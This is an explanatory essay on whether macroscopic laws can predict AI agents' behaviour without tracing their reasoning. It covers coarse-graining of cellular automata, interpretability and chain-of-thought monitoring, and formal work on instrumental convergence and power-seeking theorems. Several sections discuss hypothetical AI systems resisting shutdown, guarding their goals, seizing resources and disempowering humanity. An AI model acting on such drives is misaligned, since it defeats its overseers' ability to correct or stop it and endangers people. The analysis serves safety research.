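# Macroscopic laws for AI agents: what can be predicted without tracing their reasoning

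## What a macroscopic law is, and why one is sought for AI

A macroscopic law relates a few summary quantities of a system and can be used without knowing the system's detailed workings. The standard example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n its amount, T its temperature and R a constant. Halving the volume at a constant temperature, for example, doubles the pressure. An office room holds roughly 10^25 air molecules, and each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, according to *Prediction* (2010). Yet the law gives the air's pressure without anyone following individual molecules, because almost every arrangement of them that fits the summary quantities produces the same pressure.

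The step from molecules to pressure is an example of coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed description with a shorter one that groups many detailed states together. Similarly, an enormous number of molecular arrangements give the same thermometer reading of 20 degrees.

Some AI safety researchers want similar laws for advanced AI, which would let them predict an agent's behavior or its limits without modeling its internal reasoning. An agent here is any system that chooses actions in a way people can usefully describe as pursuing goals, such as a chess program, a commuter, or a language model that books flights.

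Candidate laws come in three kinds, which fail in different ways. A bound is a law about what no agent of a given kind can do. In thermodynamics, for example, no heat engine running between two temperatures can exceed the efficiency that Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824, and a single engine that did would refute the bound. A tendency is a law about what most agents in a specified class do, given a way of counting them. A few exceptions don't refute a tendency, but counting the agents differently may. A fitted regularity is a law that researchers find in data, estimating its constants instead of deriving them. Robert Boyle published the inverse relation between a gas's pressure and its volume in 1662, long before a molecular theory explained it. It is hard to tell from the data behind such a relation where it will stop holding.

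### The difficulty of tracing an AI's reasoning

The obvious alternative to a macroscopic law is to examine the system's internal workings. A large language model produces text through a long series of numerical operations, using billions of parameters, which are numbers set during training. Its developers can inspect every parameter, but they mostly lack an explanation of what the parameters do together. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to provide one.

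Two of the leading teams in that field have scaled back their ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving particular safety problems directly. A year later the team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a similar shift. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's old agenda was to understand models' mechanisms fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team changed its priorities partly because a complete account has proved difficult, and partly because models have misbehaved in ways that need explaining now, including cyber exploits against real people and systems. It now favours safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18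 months, and research that describes a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction, which is close to coarse-graining.

Reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem, takes much less work, but it is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

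Researchers can also find explanations where there is nothing to explain. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. When they analyzed the scans with the standard statistics of the time, some brain regions seemed to respond. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has the same problem. Several of its main methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters, which have not learned anything. They recommend continuing interpretability research with better statistics, testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

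Some researchers think the pessimism about neurons, the individual units inside a network, has gone too far. Much of the field had given up on interpreting them because they seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on the choice of thresholds. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical paper by his colleagues at the company Goodfire (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), supports his view. Shone and Dunlap (2026), working independently, report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,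 Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Understanding the individual parts of a model does not give a short account of the whole, though. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The number of parts also grows with the size of the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token (a word or piece of a word) to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

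If every neuron in an AI model can be understood, as optimists believe, AI research would be roughly where physics was with gases. Physicists could describe the motion of one molecule, but there were 10^25 of them, too many to trace individually.

### Processes with no shortcut

Some processes may be hard to predict even when scientists understand every part. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible when no method can predict it much faster than the process itself runs. Finding its state after a million steps takes about as much work as computing every step. If an agent's reasoning were like this, the only general way to find out what it will decide would be to let it finish thinking or run a copy.

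Wolfram's test cases were cellular automata, such as a row of cells that are each black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns an outcome to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Some settle down at once, while others produce patterns that look random. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, which makes it irreducible. For the same reason, some questions about its long-run behaviour are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case.

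Does irreducibility in detail rule out prediction altogether? To find out, Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried to coarse-grain all 256 rules. They grouped every N neighbouring cells into a block and gave each block a single new colour, using a mapping P that throws information away. Then they looked for a simpler rule B, acting on blocks, that would track the original rule A. For every starting row x and every number of steps t, it had to satisfy

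P(A^(N·t)(x)) = B^t(P(x)).

The left side is the result of running the original rule for N × t steps and then blurring. The right side is the result of blurring first and then running the coarse rule for only t steps. The two had to agree exactly.

*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, by Israeli and Goldenfeld, reports coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automata. Rule 146, for example, produces a complicated, seemingly random pattern. If its cells are grouped in threes, and a block counts as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128, in which black regions shrink steadily from their edges until they vanish. Rule 184 is a toy model of one-lane traffic, in which a black cell is a car that moves right if the next space is free. Grouping its cells in pairs and recording only the density of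 cars gives a three-colour automaton of empty road, flowing traffic and jams. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their symmetric variants. Israeli and Goldenfeld did not know whether they could have coarse-grained these with more computing power.

The main finding is that irreducible systems can have predictable coarse versions, but the evidence for it is weaker than 240 out of 256 suggests. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 with a proof of irreducibility, and its fully predictable coarse version is trivial. Rule 110 never generates the pattern 01010 (white, black, white, black, white), which can appear only in the starting row. The coarse version colours that pattern black and everything else white, so it is blank from the first step on. This prediction is true but very weak, in effect a bound on what the system can do. Rule 146 is far more interesting, but nobody had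 proved it irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld did show that a non-trivial case can exist, by building an automaton that runs rules 110 and 128 side by side and then ignoring the half that follows rule 110. The two halves never interact, so the example shows little more than that such a case is possible.

The coarse version sometimes merges blocks whose differences have no effect on anything later, which loses nothing important. But merging can also discard differences with large later effects, and turning a complicated rule into a simple one always does. In rule 146, for example, changing a few cells may make the detailed pattern diverge without limit in space and time while the coarse pattern stays exactly the same. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on what someone wants to know. A room's temperature doesn't help locate a particular molecule, and a law that most agents seek resources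 wouldn't help predict which server one of them will break into.

Finding a good coarse description is also hard. The procedure only checks a mapping that someone has already proposed, and even for blocks of four cells there are 65,534 non-trivial ways to map each possible block to black or white. Physicists already had pressure and temperature for gases, but there is no agreed list of equivalents for AI agents. Israeli and Goldenfeld limit their conclusion to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules, and a network with billions of learned parameters is a different kind of system. Their work therefore removes one argument against macroscopic laws for AI but doesn't provide any such laws.

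### Predicting the result without the moves

Unlike gases, agents have goals, which can help predict outcomes. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov, then the world's best-known chess player, facing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky cannot predict Kasparov's moves, and in any given position his guess at the best move would be the same for either player. But he can predict that the final position will be one of the many in which Kasparov has won. A draw or a loss would count against this prediction.

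His second example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict each turn, but he can predict that the car will end up at the airport, wherever in town the friend lives. The details can be ignored in a gas because almost all of them lead to the same pressure, and on the drive because the driver corrects for them.

To make this prediction, Yudkowsky has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. In chess, the rules supply the goal, but the goal of a trained AI system may be unknown.

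Defining "goal" precisely requires three terms. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the driver assigns a utility of 10 to arriving early, 9 to arriving just in time and 0 to missing the flight. The back roads always get the car there just in time, so their expected utility is 9. The motorway gets it there early unless there is a jam, in which case the passenger misses the flight. If the chance of a jam is 20%, the motorway's expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and a driver who maximises expected utility takes the back roads. If the chance is 5%, the motorway's expected utility is 9.5, and the driver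 takes the motorway. The driver's whole policy is to take the motorway whenever the chance of a jam is below 10%.

A reward function resembles a utility function but is used to train the system. It assigns numbers to states or actions, and a method called reinforcement learning adjusts the system's policy to increase the total. A utility function describes the choices of the trained agent, and it can differ from the reward function. For example, if trainers rewarded a self-driving car for arriving quickly on empty test roads, a utility function that values speed might fit the resulting policy better than one that values arriving.

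### Momentum or fitness

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have long disagreed about whether this vocabulary can support anything like physics. Rationality realism is the optimistic view that there is a simple and powerful theory of intelligent reasoning to be found. Sceptics think intelligence is more like evolutionary fitness than momentum. Momentum obeys precise equations, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is indispensable in biology, but no biologist can write down a short formula for the fitness of an actual animal, because it depends on the animal's whole body, genes and surroundings. Sceptics also suspect that "perfect rationality" is as empty a concept as "perfect fitness", the fitness of an organism that lives for ever and has unlimited offspring.

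The theoretical camp, centred on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, partly conceded the point. It replied that rationality may well be closer to fitness than to momentum, but that fitness is part of the theory of evolution, which biologists were right to want. Biologists have also built on that theory, for instance with kin selection, which explains why animals make sacrifices for their relatives.

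Sceptics then shifted the argument to precision. Engineers can build a search engine on top of logic gates because each layer behaves almost exactly as the layer above requires. The sceptics argued that an imprecise theory supports only conclusions one step away, such as the warning that overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. The theorists replied with an example from computer security, where a good argument rests on a few very likely assumptions and needs no exact model of the attacker. The sceptics answered that those assumptions must be true of the system people build, and that an imprecise theory makes this hard to check. Both sides agreed that their dispute was over whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough to build on in layers.

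Macroscopic laws can work with less than that. The antibiotic warning is a useful tendency. Doctors can use it to predict what will happen to a population of bacteria without identifying the mutation, and it has saved lives without a formula for fitness. A bound requires more, because it holds only as far as its assumptions are exactly true of the agent. So if the sceptics are right, tendencies and fitted regularities are more promising, and proofs about ideal agents will need a separate argument to connect them to real ones.

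Four questions apply to any candidate law:

1. What must someone know beforehand? For the gas it is amount, volume and temperature. For the drive to the airport it is the driver's goal and competence, which are much harder to measure.
2. What does the law predict or forbid? The gas law yields a number. The drive yields a destination and no route.
3. Which systems does it cover? The ideal gas law works for thin gases and goes wrong as a gas nears the point of turning liquid. Yudkowsky's prediction covers drivers who want to reach the airport and can.
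4. What observation would count against it? A thin gas at the wrong pressure would do for the first. The second is slippery, because after a missed flight one can always decide that the driver never meant to get there. It is a real prediction only if someone has pinned down the goal and the competence before the car sets off.

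## Instrumental convergence: what can be predicted when an agent's goals are unknown

Yudkowsky could predict that his friend's car would reach the airport because he knew where his friend wanted to go. A future AI system's goals may be unknown. Instrumental convergence is the claim that some prediction is still possible, because agents with many different final goals (what they want for its own sake) share some instrumental goals (what they want because it helps them get something else). For example, a florist and a bank robber both need a working van, though for different purposes.

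In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He argued that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being unplugged, because it could then no longer play chess. He argued that it would also steal resources and break into other machines to copy itself. The argument applies to any system that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is and however the system was built.

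Steve Omohundro expected almost every sufficiently powerful AI system to improve itself, make its goals explicit, choose rationally, guard its utility function against changes, protect itself from harm, and acquire space, time, matter and energy. He called these "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless something counteracts them.

Even in this early version, Omohundro described three exceptions in which an agent would change its own utility function. The function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for storing a different one. It might take up so much memory that the agent benefits from deleting the parts it never expects to use. Or the agent might give itself a desire for revenge and show it to its rivals to deter attacks.

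The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it its standard form in 2012. He listed five instrumental goals: self-preservation, preservation of final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He paired this thesis with the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a brilliant agent might want only to calculate the digits of pi. We couldn't infer this goal from its intelligence, but Bostrom thought such an agent would often have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats, and people could be both resources and threats. This prediction doesn't cover the agent's methods.

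### Three claims under one name

Bostrom's statement of the thesis contains an inference. It starts from the claim that certain things would help agents to achieve their goals, and concludes that many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two and adds a third:

- Goal Realization: certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals, in a wide range of situations.
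- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Goal Pursuit is harder to establish than Goal Realization because agents usually want more than one thing. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *Instrumental Divergence*, by Gallow, gives a similar example that doesn't depend on moral concerns. A billion dollars would help Gallow too, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because that would take time he values more than the money, and he might fail.

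Some people reply that acquiring resources would have only small downsides for a superintelligent agent. Gallow objects that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about its desires. That seems right about downsides, but the agent's odds of success should still rise with its ability, whatever it wants.

Goal Pursuit can also be tested by experiment. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) measured the share of answers expressing such goals in one language model with 7 billion parameters. The share rose from 25% to 38% before reinforcement learning began, peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning and then fell to 12%.

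The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the third claim, is a matter of degree. Most people pursue money, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. Thorstad points out that this is partly because most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail. An argument that power-seeking AI will cause a catastrophe needs this third claim, and evidence for the other two does not establish it.

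Even Goal Realization is vague. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On one account, from decision theory, something promotes an agent's goals if it raises the agent's expected utility.

### An agent with random goals

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory to find out how much of the thesis can be proved. He models the agent's situation as a decision tree with a finite number of final outcomes, at least three. The agent starts at one end and follows branches until it reaches an outcome. At some forks the agent chooses the branch, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities.

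A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every fork where it has a choice, possibly at random. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each final outcome. From each position in the tree, the agent can therefore still obtain a particular set of lotteries. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the branch whose set contains the lottery it likes best. Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility, though he is sceptical of some well-known arguments that they must.

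Not knowing the agent's goals means treating its utility function as random. Tarsney puts utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and imposes three conditions on how they are drawn:

- Symmetry: swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely utility function, so no outcome is a favourite in advance.
- Regularity: nothing is ruled out. Any region of possible utility functions that has some volume also has some probability.
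- Non-uniformity: the probability that the agent likes all outcomes equally is zero, because such an agent would have no goals.

A "random agent" maximises a utility function drawn in this way and picks at random when options tie. Many distributions meet the conditions, including ones where the utilities of different outcomes are correlated and ones where most utilities are high or most are low. A result counts only if it holds for all of these distributions.

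Suppose a random agent has two options, A and B, and some measure ranks A above B. The measure is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose A as B, strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose A, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses A with probability 1.

### Four definitions of power

Roughly, an agent has more power when it can obtain a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney gives four precise definitions of "wider" and proves a result about each.

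| Definition | A gives more power than B if... | Chance that a random agent chooses A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | More than 50% |
| Interiority | A offers every lottery that B offers, and everything close to each of them | 100% |
| Permuted inclusion | A passes the inclusion test once some outcomes in B have swapped labels | At least 50% |
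| Permuted interiority | A passes the interiority test once some outcomes in B have swapped labels | More than 50% |

As an example of inclusion, suppose the left door leads to a choice of tea or coffee, and the right door leads only to tea. Ignoring exact ties, half of all random agents prefer coffee to tea, so they go left. The others will end up with tea either way, so they toss a coin. In total, 75% go left.

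The general proof has the same two parts. First, the agent can't do worse with A, because anything it could get from B is still available. Second, some agents do strictly better. Suppose A offers a lottery that B doesn't. B's lotteries form a convex set, meaning the agent can also get any mixture of them by randomising. A standard theorem in geometry then guarantees that a flat surface can separate the extra lottery from the whole set, so some utility function ranks that lottery above everything in B. Slightly different utility functions do too, and by regularity this group has some positive probability p. Agents in this group always choose A. In the worst case, all other agents are indifferent and toss a coin, so the chance of A is at least 1/2 + p/2. But p may be tiny, so "more likely than not" could mean 50.001%.

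If interiority holds, every random agent chooses A, except for a group with probability zero. Suppose the right door leads to a machine that serves tea, coffee or water with a probability of 1/3 each. The left door leads to the same machine with a dial that can move those probabilities a little in any direction. Any agent that isn't indifferent between the three drinks can use the dial to shift probability from a drink it likes less to one it likes more. In general, an agent can improve on the best lottery in B by shifting a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Interiority guarantees that the improved lottery is in A, so the agent chooses A.

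Both definitions require A to offer everything in B, which is restrictive. A choice between tea and coffee seems to give just as much power as a choice between coffee and water, although neither includes the other. The permuted definitions allow for this by letting outcomes swap labels before the comparison. For permuted inclusion, though, having more options may give no advantage at all. Suppose the right door gives tea with probability 1/2, coffee with 1/3 and water with 1/6. The left door leads to a choice between two lotteries:

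- tea 1/3, coffee 1/2, water 1/6
- tea 1/6, coffee 2/3, water 1/6

If tea and coffee swap labels, the right door's lottery becomes the left door's first lottery. The left door also offers an extra lottery, so it gives more power. But agents that prefer tea to coffee go right and those that prefer coffee go left, so random agents split evenly. The extra lottery doesn't change this split because it is useful only to agents that would go left without it.

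A regains an advantage under permuted interiority, which means that it contains a relabelled copy of B with room to spare on all sides. By symmetry, a random agent is as likely to prefer B to the copy as the other way round. The extra room lets A also offer something slightly better than the copy, which is enough to win over agents that only slightly prefer B. Other agents strongly want something that only B offers, so a random agent is more likely to prefer A but not certain to.

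### Is this trivial?

According to Gallow, power is trivially useful if it is defined as the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without giving anything up. But this doesn't imply that superintelligent robots will seek power, just as the usefulness of free birthday candles doesn't imply that they will collect candles.

Tarsney replies that his definitions don't mention the agent's own ends, and that his results are theorems, though elementary ones. He adds that they have consequences for what agents will risk. Suppose an agent can either stay in a weak position or gamble on reaching one that is stronger in the sense of interiority, with probability p that the gamble ends badly. Any agent that isn't indifferent to everything will gamble if p is small enough. This prediction is modest, because how small p must be depends on the unknown utility function, and it might be one in a billion.

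Tarsney argues that the definitions cover several of the goals that Omohundro and Bostrom listed. A dead agent has only one lottery available, over what happens without it. A living agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival offers at least as much as death and usually more. Free information never shrinks the set of lotteries either, because the agent can ignore it. Money, energy and computing power satisfy interiority if they help with every possible end, which Tarsney admits is quite an idealisation. He also concedes that real options will rarely, if ever, satisfy inclusion or interiority, because almost every choice rules out some possibilities.

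### No complete ranking

Tarsney proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of options and predict what random agents choose. His proof works for three or more outcomes. With four, it goes as follows.

The first option lets the agent remove one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please might hate one outcome (utility 0) and be equally happy with the other three (utility 1). It prefers the first option, because removing the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while raising a good one leaves the bad one with a probability of 1/6 and gives an expected utility of 5/6.

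By contrast, an agent that is hard to please wants one outcome and finds the others worthless. It prefers raising the probability of the outcome it wants, which gives it an expected utility of 1/2, to removing a worthless outcome, which gives it 1/3.

If nearly all random agents are easy to please, nearly all of them will remove an outcome, but if nearly all are hard to please, nearly all will raise one. Both populations can satisfy symmetry, regularity and non-uniformity, as long as they include a few agents of every other kind. A complete ranking must place one option above the other or rank them equally, so it will be wrong for at least one of the two populations.

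A numerical measure of power does not help predict which option agents pick. One natural candidate is the agent's average ability to cause an event, where an event is any set of outcomes. This is the highest probability the agent can give each event, averaged over all events. Four outcomes form 16 events, counting the empty set. Both options score exactly 31/48, or about 0.65, yet almost every agent in the first population picks one and almost every agent in the second picks the other.

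One kind of agent wants power that protects it from the worst case, while the other wants power that gives it a better chance at the best case. To predict which option an agent will choose, we need to know something about where its goals came from.

### Gallow's random agent

Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, but he finds less convergence. His agent, Sia, assigns a value to each "world", a complete way that things might turn out. These values are drawn independently, each from a distribution that is symmetric around the same mean.

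In a one-off decision between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, no matter what the acts are. This is consistent with Tarsney, because an act with no choices after it produces a single lottery, and none of his definitions ranks one single lottery above another. The even odds depend on Gallow's assumption that good and bad surprises are equally likely. They would not hold if, for example, exactly one of coffee, water and tea would satisfy Sia, and each was equally likely to be the one. She would then have a two-in-three chance of preferring a coin toss between coffee and water to a certain cup of tea.

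When an agent whose goals are unknown has three or more acts to choose from, she is more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. The expected utility of an act with uncertain outcomes is an average over many possible worlds, so it tends to be middling. An act with a certain outcome can be very good or very bad for her, which makes it more likely to be the best act available, and also the worst. Gallow proves this for desires that follow a normal distribution. The bias is limited, because each of n acts has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being chosen, which is 25% with three acts and 12.5% with four.

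In sequences of choices, Sia favours acts that leave her more choices later. Suppose she is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and taking one ends the game. If each prize is equally likely to be the one she values most, there is a 90% chance that she will wait on the first day. For the same reason, she tends to preserve her desires. If she keeps them, she can later choose whichever of two outcomes they favour, but if she changes them, she will choose according to her new desires. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require goal preservation.

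Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement. Suppose Sia, an agent whose goals are unknown, can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. If she plans the whole sequence in advance and sticks to her plan, she will probably play, because most of the available plans begin that way. She is biased towards choices that leave her more options. Surviving often does that, but here the safe option leaves her no further choices.

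Gallow and Tarsney disagree most deeply about what counts as an outcome. Gallow's worlds include a record of what Sia did, so she may care which door she went through as well as what she drank. He thinks real decisions are like this. An agent that loves calculating pi might not want to interrupt its work to turn humanity into raw materials, and we shouldn't rule that out by assumption. But if every outcome records the door, the two doors have no outcomes in common, so inclusion and interiority never apply. Permuted interiority doesn't apply either, because choosing one door rules out every outcome behind the other. Permuted inclusion still applies, but it guarantees only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the option with more power.

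How much this matters depends on how strongly agents care about the path. In the example with tea or coffee on the left and tea on the right, 75% of random agents went left. If tea from the left and tea from the right are separate outcomes with independent values, there are three equally likely favourites, two of them on the left, so the figure drops to 67%. But these values seem unlikely to be independent, because most agents that like tea from one door should like it from the other. The more closely the two values match, the closer the figure gets to 75%.

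Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support the view that superintelligent AI would cause an existential catastrophe by default. He warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Tarsney notes that the stakes matter too, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

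### When near-absolute power is within reach

Absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It removes the conflict between agents that are easy to please and agents that are hard to please, because both can have their favourite outcome. No other position offers any agent higher expected utility. Absolute power is probably impossible, but expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so a position close to it is almost as attractive.

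The prediction is therefore strongest for an agent that has a good chance of near-absolute power. Even then, it depends on how much the agent values its present position. Suppose success is worth almost 1 to the agent and failure is worth 0. If its present position is worth 0.1, it will try for power whenever its chance of success is above about 10%, but if its present position is worth 0.9, it needs a chance of about 90%. Agents that are easy to please may well value their present position that highly. In a world like today's, where many powerful actors hold each other in check and a bid for power carries great risks, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do.

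An agent might also dislike seeking power for its own sake, apart from any consequences. Tarsney accepts that this would prevent certainty that the agent will seek power, since a strong enough aversion can outweigh any benefit. But someone who knows nothing about the agent's preferences has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it, so the weaker forms of convergence might still hold.

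One agent's power also doesn't always come at the expense of others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. People compete for power when they want different toppings and refuse to give way, so whether an AI system that seeks power would also try to take it from humans depends partly on what each side wants.

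## The power-seeking theorems

The first formal model of instrumental convergence dealt with a conflict over resources. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divided the universe into regions, with people living in one of them. Each region has a state that changes at every time step depending on what the agent does there. The agent divides a stock of resources among the regions. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and those actions may consume or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states.

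An agent is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that returns all the resources it uses and at some point produces more, as a solar farm does with energy. Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region that offers a cheap lunch, and the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere than it ever could without them. Then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region, because doing so brings a gain elsewhere and the agent doesn't mind what happens to the region. A further theorem shows that an agent that cares about the region, but only up to some amount, still extracts resources if the gain elsewhere is larger than that amount.

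Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world made of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit to flip a 0 to a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but gives more weight to some regions than others. If it gives the human region no weight and there are enough 0s elsewhere, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's bits, or all but one. If it does give the region weight, it still burns some bits, sets others to 1 and leaves at most one 0, regardless of what the inhabitants would have preferred.

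Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful AI could take resources from both space and Earth, in reply to the suggestion that it would ignore humanity because space holds so much energy. The agent would gain from stripping the Earth if doing so yielded more resources than it used, and each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day. In their model, the agent trades with people only while trade gains it more than force would.

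Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds this plausible but not very new. He gives the example that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He adds that the weights in the toy world come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers. If they gave the human region a large weight, the agent would move resources into it. Both points seem right. The theorems hold for every agent that meets their conditions, but one condition is that the agent cares little enough about people, and nobody knows whether a future AI will meet it.

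### States, actions and rewards

Later theorems count goals instead of assuming one. They use the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached its present state. Here rewards belong to states, and the agent collects a state's reward for every time step it spends there. A reward t steps away is worth γ^t times as much as the same reward now, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% as much as the same reward now. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected discounted total reward.

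Suppose an agent has two buttons. One shuts it down for ever, and the other takes it to a junction, from which it must go to a library, a workshop or a garden and stay there for ever.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) describe each option by its visit distribution, a list of the discounted number of time steps the agent spends in each state. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the entries in each list add up to 10, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Pressing the shutdown button gives 1 for the starting state and 9 for the shutdown state. Going to the library gives 1 for the starting state, 0.9 for the junction and 8.1 for the library. An option's value is the sum, over all states, of the state's reward times its entry in the list. The set of all lists available from a state s, written F(s), therefore contains everything about the options that could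 matter to an agent with this kind of goal.

### Power as an average

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in s, V*(s) is the total discounted reward an optimal policy would collect starting from s, and E is the average over some distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount weights on the remaining steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. Power is the reward per step that an agent could expect if it received a random goal and pursued it perfectly.

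Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A shut-down agent gets the reward of one state, which is 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. An agent at the junction can pick the best of three states, whose reward is 3/4 on average, so its power is 3/4. With n states to choose from, an agent's power is n/(n + 1), so the first few options add far more power than later ones.

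A very patient agent spends almost all its time in its final state, so the reward at the junction hardly matters. Shutdown is then optimal only if it has the highest reward of the four final states, which has probability 1/4. For a less patient agent, the reward at the junction also affects the choice, and the probability that shutdown is optimal is 1/2 − γ/4. That is 27.5% when γ is 0.9, and close to 50% when γ is close to 0. So the example predicts that agents will avoid shutdown only to the extent that they plan ahead.

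Agents don't always tend to choose the action that leads to more power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the first action is optimal only a third of the time. After taking it, the agent can still reach every place it could settle after the second action, but for most goals this route is a detour.

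### Counting reward functions

The figures of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 depend on how the rewards are distributed. If every reward function under consideration rewarded only shutdown, no state would have more power than shutdown. To avoid choosing a distribution, Turner and colleagues count permutations. They take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states.

Suppose the rewards for the four final states are 10, 5, 2 and 0. Of the 24 ways to assign them, six put the 10 on shutdown, and the other 18 send a patient agent to the library, the workshop or the garden. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour one option over another if, for any set of rewards, at least as many assignments favour the first option as favour the second. Ties are possible, so "most" can mean exactly half. The definition also counts every assignment equally, although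 they acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice.

The theorems apply when one set of options contains a copy of another. Set A contains a copy of set B if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every option in B into an option in A. Tarsney's permuted inclusion is a similar idea in a more general setting.

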